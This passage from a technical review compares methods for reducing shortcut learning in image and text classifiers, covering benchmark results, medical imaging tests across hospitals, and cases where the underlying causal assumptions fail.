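| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Held-out data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM was clearly better only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test environment, which a developer wouldn't have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

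Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Change is Hard*, testing 20 methods on 12 collections of images, text and medical data. They tried 16 settings for each method and trained more than 10,000 networks. The main experiment used no auxiliary labels, even for choosing settings, so methods that normally balance groups balanced the class labels instead. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the methods. The two-hospital X-rays follow the design that Puli and colleagues used to test nuisance-randomised distillation.

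| | All 12 datasets | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Two-hospital X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.9% | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 50.1% |
| Resampling | 64.3% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 61.0% | 66.8% | 55.0% |
| Group DRO | 64.5% | 73.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 59.2% |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | 60.1% | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 57.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 66.2% | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 60.8% |

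Last-layer retraining had the best average, but simple resampling was only two points behind. Gains were small on the two public text collections, and on MultiNLI the best method beat ordinary training by 0.4 points.

Yang and colleagues also tested balancing the data separately for training the representation and for training the last layer. On datasets where a shortcut was the main problem, balancing for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, but balancing for the representation lowered it by 0.3. Neither helped when some groups were missing from the training data.

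Networks with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a classifier's predictions of a label that are correct. A detector with higher worst-group accuracy can therefore miss fewer patients in a rare group but raise more false alarms.

### Choosing a network without group labels

The same benchmark tested ways of deciding when to stop training if nobody has labelled V. On six datasets, stopping at the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best possible. The gap was 8.4 points when training stopped at the highest AUROC, and 1.8 points when it stopped at the highest accuracy on whichever label the network classified less accurately.

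This last criterion, called worst-class accuracy, works when the shortcut lowers accuracy much more on one label than on the other. It would fail on the invented collection of 1,000 birds, because a developer using it would choose the rule that uses only the background. That rule gets 90% of waterbirds and 90% of landbirds right, while the classifier that uses only the bird has a worst-class accuracy of 85%.

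### Five corrections with very few examples

Delzer and Bender tested five methods under much harsher conditions, meant to resemble medical projects with little data. They used five image tasks:

- **Squares.** The label is the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling.** The label is whether a celebrity is smiling, and the shortcut is how opaque an added watermark is.
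- **Blond.** The label is whether a celebrity is blond, and the shortcut is the person's sex.
- **Tissue.** The label is whether a slide shows cancer, and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles.** The label is whether a rat follicle is growing, and the shortcut is its size.

They made two versions of each of the first four collections. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut is split evenly in one class and 98% to 2% in the other. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, so each rare group contains eight training and two validation images. The follicle collection is larger, and its association between shortcut and label arose naturally.

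They trained one network per dataset from random parameters and applied each correction to that network. Three of the corrections are last-layer retraining, group DRO and counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images that a teacher has labelled. The other two are forms of Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Both look for a direction in the representation that corresponds to the shortcut, often the difference, within one class, between the average representations of images with V=1 and V=0. P-ClArC removes the differences between images along this direction. RR-ClArC continues training with a penalty for changes in the network's output along it.

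The first table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups, with true group labels for the methods that need them.

| Average group accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | Counterfactual distillation | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
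| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
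| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The second table shows the same networks' accuracy in their worst group.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | Counterfactual distillation | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
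| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
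| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Its lead over RR-ClArC was smaller in the worst group, and on asymmetric tissue slides it lowered accuracy in that group. Delzer and Bender couldn't explain that failure, partly because judging whether an edited slide is realistic takes a pathologist's expertise.

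Several features of the design favoured this method. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, so the method had information that the others lacked. Last-layer retraining normally uses held-out images, but here it reused training images, usually only 32 of them. In most cases the network already classified all of these correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to repair one that had already memorised its rare examples.

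Because Bender helped develop counterfactual knowledge distillation, the study isn't an independent test of that method. It also used only one starting network per dataset, so the tables don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

The follicle results are closest to ordinary use, because the shortcut occurred naturally and last-layer retraining had 93 images per group. In average group accuracy, the method that took the least effort came within 1.2 points of the one that took the most. The test set had only about 150 images, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

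### Labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions a network relies on. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets.

| Average group accuracy (%), SpRAy labels | Uncorrected | Counterfactual distillation (no group labels) | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
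| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 90.4 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 54.0 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 68.8 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 76.1 |

Most scores fell, and the follicle network did worse with RR-ClArC than with no correction. SpRAy labelled the squares almost perfectly, but on the symmetric smiling task only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. On the blond task, it often grouped photographs by background colour instead of by sex.

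Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters.

### Two validation images per rare group

Choosing settings wasn't easy even with correct labels. When a rare group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average accuracy over four groups by 12.5 points.

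Searching over many settings makes this worse. Suppose every candidate network has a 40% chance of getting each rare image right, independently of the others. The chance that a candidate gets all four rare validation images right is then 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. A search through 100 candidates would produce about two or three with perfect scores on those four images, even though they would get most other rare images wrong.

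Delzer and Bender found cases where the settings that scored best on validation data did not do best on test data. With P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond task, removing the shortcut direction at the sixth layer gave the best test accuracy, but the first layer scored best on the validation images. With RR-ClArC and SpRAy labels on the symmetric smiling task, the chosen network reached 57.0%. The candidate ranked twelfth on validation data would have done about as well as the best network chosen with true labels, which reached 68.7%. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had fewer settings to choose, which probably made them less vulnerable to validation scores that were high by chance.

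### Tests in other hospitals

Yang and Zhang, who led *Change is Hard*, later studied with colleagues what happens when a corrected network moves to a new hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), they trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives, using age, race, sex, or race and sex combined as V. For each disease, they measured the gap between patient groups in the share of cases the network missed. When the task was to recognise healthy X-rays, they measured the gap in how often the network wrongly cleared sick patients.

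The corrections worked on new patients from the original hospital. For detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a 20-point gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100, which group DRO and adversarial removal could close with a similar AUROC. However, for recognising healthy X-rays, the predicted probabilities of fairer networks matched the true rates less evenly across groups.

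Fairness often did not carry over to the other hospitals, although AUROC generally did. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Moving a network to a new hospital can also affect some patient groups more than others. A network trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays showed almost no gap between men and women there. In Boston, the rate at which it wrongly cleared sick patients rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

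Choosing the network that was fairest in Boston was therefore not the best way to get one that was fair elsewhere. It worked better to choose the network whose representation encoded the least about the attribute, and adversarial removal gave the smallest average gaps at the new sites. Brown and colleagues found encoding a poor guide to fairness, but mainly when they compared networks trained on different data. Among networks trained on the same data, both teams found cases where stronger encoding went with less fairness. Encoding may help a developer choose among such networks, but it doesn't show how much any one of them uses the attribute.

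*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that specificity (the share of healthy patients a system correctly clears) fell by up to 24% when researchers tested systems on outside data. Sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) stayed above 85% in most of these tests. Shortcuts are only one possible cause of the drop in specificity.

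*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) suggests that some networks need only a correction to their scores. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. An ordinarily trained network had an AUROC of 0.23 when the test data broke the association between drain and disease. Recalibrating the network to correct for the different rates of disease in each group raised its score on the paper's summary measure from 0.37 to 0.73. Last-layer retraining reached 0.56, or 0.62 with recalibration. This fits the earlier formula for a perfect learner, in which the shortcut adds a separate term to the log-odds, and that term can be subtracted.

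### Why published rankings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose settings. *SAGE* (2026) reports that JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% with group labels for the validation data and 40.6% without them, even though its average accuracy is 88.0% in both cases.

New papers also differ in how they get results for competing methods. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) ran group DRO and JTT with the settings their inventors recommended and didn't tune them for its own data, which can make a method look worse than it is. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) copied results from the original papers where it could, so differences in tuning and equipment may affect its comparison.

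Results also depend on the starting network. In the 2023 benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy. Part of a method's apparent advantage can therefore come from the network it starts with.

Last-layer retraining came first in that benchmark but last on average in Delzer and Bender's. Differences in pretraining and in the number of labelled images may explain this. Delzer and Bender's networks started from random parameters, and most had only eight examples per group for fitting the new last layer.

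Finally, researchers often create or strengthen the shortcut themselves, and how strong they make it affects the result. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds fell from 64.9% to 46.4% when the association rose from 95% to 100%.

Success on a convenient dataset may not carry over to medical images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) tested a method that weakens the influence of shortcut regions when a network is in use. The method brought significant gains on CelebA but only modest ones on chest X-rays. One possible reason is that fluid around the lungs doesn't always appear in the same place, so a single map of the regions to weaken or strengthen fits some patients poorly.

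## When the causal assumptions fail

The guarantees for weights and penalties hold only under the causal model's assumptions, and real data can violate any of these. Some violations leave too little information to remove the shortcut, while others mean that removing it also discards something useful.

### Combinations that never occur

Suppose the invented collection had 500 waterbirds on water, none on land, 50 landbirds on water and 450 on land. Calculating the importance weight for waterbirds on land would require dividing by zero. The landbirds on water would still let a classifier learn how the two kinds of bird differ. But a rule that identifies waterbirds by their appearance alone would fit every training photograph, and so would a rule that also requires the bird to be on water. The two rules disagree only about waterbirds on land. Makar and D'Amour call a classifier's behaviour on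 such missing combinations "unlearnable" from the data. If the landbirds on water were missing too, a rule that used only the background would also fit every photograph.

Overlap becomes harder to satisfy as the number of shortcuts grows. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. Each image shows a city car, such as a sedan, or a country vehicle, such as a truck. The background and an object beside the car each match the type of car in 95% of images. According to *GRIT* (2025), each type has 4,000 training images, but the background and the object both mismatch in only 10 of them. With a third independent shortcut of the same strength, the expected number of images per type in which all three mismatched would be 0.5.

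Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, added four shortcuts to 8,000 photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint pattern. Each matched the label 95% of the time, so the group with all four mismatched was almost certainly empty. Worst-group accuracy was 0% with ordinary training, 34.4% with group DRO and 43.6% with last-layer retraining. Training on edited images in which all four shortcuts varied at random raised it to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

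The surest remedy is to collect or create the missing combinations. A few examples may be enough if the network already represents the content, as Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained networks did even when every training bird matched its background. But Alavi's network started from random parameters, and retraining only its last layer on the edited images gave just 19.0%. If the missing combinations are unavailable, the developer can restrict the classifier to the combinations it was trained on.

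### Content that looks different for each value of V

Makar and D'Amour's example, mentioned earlier, is a heart condition that looks different on children's and adults' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Suppose that other parts of the recording reveal the patient's age, and that a certain wave appears in the following shares of recordings (the numbers are invented):

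| | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90% | 10% |
| Children | 30% | 70% |

The wave is a sign of disease in adults and of health in children. Under P°, where half the patients are ill and half are adults, a classifier that used only the wave would be right 60% of the time. One that also used age would be right 80% of the time (90% for adults and 70% for children). The best predictor under P° therefore uses V, contrary to the result for separable content.

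This predictor is not risk-invariant either, because its accuracy is 88% if nine in ten patients are adults and 72% if nine in ten are children. No classifier can exceed 70% for children in this example, so a classifier that was equally accurate for adults and children would have to make extra errors on adults. The MMD penalty pushes the model toward this, because the correct probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for adults but 0.7 and 0.3 for children.

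Using the weights without the penalty is safer here. The weights remove the association between age and disease but still let the classifier treat the same wave differently at different ages. A clinic usually knows the patient's age, so the developer can also supply it as an input or train a separate classifier for each age group. The developer should report accuracy separately for each group.

Text can have the same problem. Veitch and colleagues imagine that the actor Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres. His name then helps predict a film's rating only when combined with its genre.

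### Features that V influences but that remain useful

Counterfactual invariance rules out every feature that V influences, including features that help predict the label everywhere. In Veitch and colleagues' example, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. If V is enthusiasm, an invariant predictor can't use the detail that enthusiasm produces to predict helpfulness.

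Suppose half of all reviewers are enthusiastic, and 70% of enthusiastic reviewers and 30% of the others write detailed reviews. On every website, readers find 80% of detailed reviews and 20% of brief ones helpful. If detail is the only useful feature, an invariant predictor has to give every review a 50% chance of being helpful, for a logistic loss of 0.69. A predictor that uses detail has a loss of 0.50, however many reviewers are enthusiastic. The invariant predictor therefore doesn't have the lowest worst-case loss, as in the earlier example of a disease that leaves a mark only in men.

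V can also be a real cause of the label. If age raises the risk of a disease, a classifier that ignores age loses information at every hospital. The bird classifier also lost information by ignoring the background, but unlike ignoring age, this could improve its accuracy if the association between background and label later changed.

A penalty can be too strict even for content that V doesn't influence. Suppose people who review books are both more positive and more thorough than people who review clothes. Detailed reviews then tend to be more positive, although the sentiment doesn't cause the detail. The plain penalty would discourage the classifier from using detail. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards more than necessary in such cases.

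Before removing a feature, a developer with data from several places can check whether it predicts the label equally well in all of them. This check can identify features whose relationship to the label already varies, but it can't guarantee that a consistent relationship will hold elsewhere.

### Changes in how common each label is

Makar and D'Amour's training data contained 30% pneumonia patients. Suppose a clinic where only 5% of patients have pneumonia uses the ideal predictor from those data. Its probabilities will be too high, even though it uses no shortcut. If the disease looks the same in both places, the correction is

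new odds = old odds × (odds of the label in use / odds of the label in training)

For a patient with a score of 0.60, the corrected odds are 1.5 × (0.053 / 0.43), or about 0.18, which is a probability of 0.16. The correction shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so the AUROC doesn't change, but decisions based on a fixed threshold can. If the network still uses a shortcut, the correction also has to account for the association between V and the label.

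Tests of risk invariance need a similar adjustment. Zheng and Makar, like Makar and D'Amour, suggest comparing reweighted losses. For example, the earlier classifier, which got 90% of waterbirds and 80% of landbirds right, scored 85% or 88% depending on how common waterbirds were. Giving each kind of bird half the weight makes both figures 85%.

This correction applies to anti-causal data. In causal-direction prediction, a change in the label's share may mean that the relationship between content and label has changed. Suppose detail makes book reviews more helpful but not clothing reviews. The overall relationship between detail and helpfulness votes then depends on how many reviews are about books. Veitch and colleagues note that this kind of interaction can make it impossible to learn a predictor for a new setting from the old data.

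### Errors in the auxiliary label

Even a few errors in V can undo much of the benefit of balancing, because the common groups are so much larger than the rare ones. Suppose 10% of the backgrounds in the bird collection have the wrong label. Of the 50 waterbirds on land, 45 keep the right label, but 45 of the 450 waterbirds on water are mislabeled as being on land. Half of the 90 waterbirds recorded as being on land are then actually on water.

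Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, give a formula for what happens next. If a share p of the auxiliary labels is wrong at random and each rare group makes up a share r of the data, its recorded share is

q = (1 − p) × r + p × (0.5 − r)

After balancing by the recorded labels, its true share is

(1 − p) × r / 4q + p × r / [4 × (0.5 − q)]

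In the bird example, q is 0.09 and the true share is 12.8%, not the intended 25%. About 74% of the birds still match their background after balancing, so the shortcut term in a perfect learner's log-odds falls only from 2.2 to about 1.1. Stromberg and colleagues proved, for a simplified linear model, that worst-group accuracy declines smoothly towards the level reached by ordinary training as the error rate approaches 50%.

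They then flipped auxiliary labels at random in real datasets and retrained the last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy for different shares of wrong labels. The last method listed for each dataset doesn't use V in training.

| | 0% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, weighting by group | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| CelebA, weighting by label only | 73.9% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
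| CelebA, groups inferred from mistakes | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI, weighting by group | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| MultiNLI, weighting by label only | 65.1% | 65.1% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| MultiNLI, groups inferred from mistakes | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |

On MultiNLI, an error rate of 10% removed nearly all the benefit of knowing V. On CelebA, weighting by group still improved on the 44.3% from unweighted retraining when the error rate was 20%, but most of that gain came from balancing the labels. Errors made no difference on Waterbirds because the images used for retraining were already balanced.

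The method that infers groups resembles JTT. It trains a linear classifier with such a strong penalty on its weights that the classifier should use little besides the shortcut, and then gives more weight to the examples the classifier gets wrong. The method works better than using V once about 10% of the labels are wrong. However, it relies on the same assumption as JTT, and the researchers chose its settings on held-out data with correct labels.

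The developer can also treat group membership as uncertain, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) does. In the bird example, a photograph recorded as a waterbird on land would count as having a 50% chance of belonging to that group. If the developer can check a small sample by hand, the method in *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) can estimate V for the rest.

These results concern random errors. But V is often a proxy for the factor that matters, as star ratings are for sentiment, and a proxy's errors can be systematic. Suppose V records the hospital, but the shortcut is the type of X-ray machine, and each hospital uses a portable machine for its sickest patients. Balancing the data by hospital would not remove the association between machine and disease.

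### Several shortcuts at once

Li and Evtimov's team used UrbanCars to test what happens when a developer labels only one of two shortcuts. The table shows accuracy with ordinary training and with subsampling. A background or object is "misleading" if it is the kind that usually appears with the other type of car.

| Labels used to balance | Average | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
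|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing by object fixed the errors caused by misleading objects, but accuracy on misleading backgrounds fell from 82.3% to 32.9%. Group DRO and last-layer retraining showed the same pattern less strongly. Balancing by both labels avoided the problem, but it left only about 80 of the 8,000 images, which probably explains the low average.

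Methods that infer groups from a network's early mistakes, such as JTT, also had trouble. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions mostly followed the background. After two passes, they followed the background and the object about equally. JTT increased reliance on the object when the first network was stopped after one pass, and on the background when it was stopped after two.

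In Alavi's linear model, this can happen even if the network doesn't start using the second shortcut more. The content and each shortcut add to the score when they point to the right label and subtract from it when they don't, and the answer is correct if the total is positive. Suppose the content contributes 1, the background 1.5 and the object 1.

| | Both shortcuts in use | Object removed | Both removed |
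|---|---|---|---|
| Neither misleading | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only background misleading | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Only object misleading | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both misleading | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

When only the background is misleading, the object and the content together outweigh it. Without the object, the content alone is not enough, and the answer becomes wrong. The model also predicts that, after this removal, accuracy on misleading backgrounds no longer depends on the object. The subsampling results fit this well, with accuracies of 32.9% and 30.7%.

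In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, so a developer who tracks only that metric could miss the damage to other groups. On UrbanCars, the groups with one misleading feature are 19 times as large as those with two. The model also implies that a developer doesn't have to remove every shortcut, as long as the content outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

Alavi tested these predictions on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on birds where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In the cat and dog experiment, Alavi added four more shortcuts and removed only the original four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points in groups where only the added shortcuts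 were misleading, so removing some shortcuts gave no protection against the rest.

Ordinary photographs also provide some evidence. Li and Evtimov's team found that networks trained on ImageNet treat a watermark in Chinese characters as a sign of a cardboard carton. Adding the watermark to every test image lowered one standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures made a network less dependent on texture, but the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. That difference is three of the 50 carton images in the test set, so it is much weaker evidence than the results on UrbanCars.

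Later work confirmed and reduced the problem. *ExMap* reports that retraining the last layer using only background labels widened the gap for misleading objects. The next table lists several remedies tested on UrbanCars. The first number is accuracy when both features mislead, and the others are worst-group accuracy.

| Remedy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate last layers for each kind of edited image (Li, Evtimov and colleagues) | 90.8% |
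| Concepts discovered without shortcut labels | 80.0% |
| Exact edits of both shortcuts (Alavi) | 94.1% |
| Edits by an image generator (Alavi) | 72.0% |

The second figure comes from *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024). The two highest figures required edits designed for the known shortcuts. Alavi's generated edits did worse mainly because they often failed to change the shortcut. On the datasets where this could be checked, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

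### Deciding which associations are spurious

More data can reduce several of these problems, but it can't determine which associations a classifier should ignore. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide this for each application. In their example, using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion may be reasonable in one application but not in another.

Two users of the bird collection could have opposite needs. A survey team that photographs birds at the same lakes and woods every year can expect the 90% association to continue, so the perfect learner from the earlier example, which also used the background, would serve it better than a classifier that used only the bird. A rescue group looking for seabirds that storms have blown inland needs to recognise waterbirds on land. The perfect learner would get every one of those birds wrong, because it follows the background when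 the bird and background conflict. The photographs and labels are the same in both cases, so someone who knows how the classifier will be used has to choose between the two.
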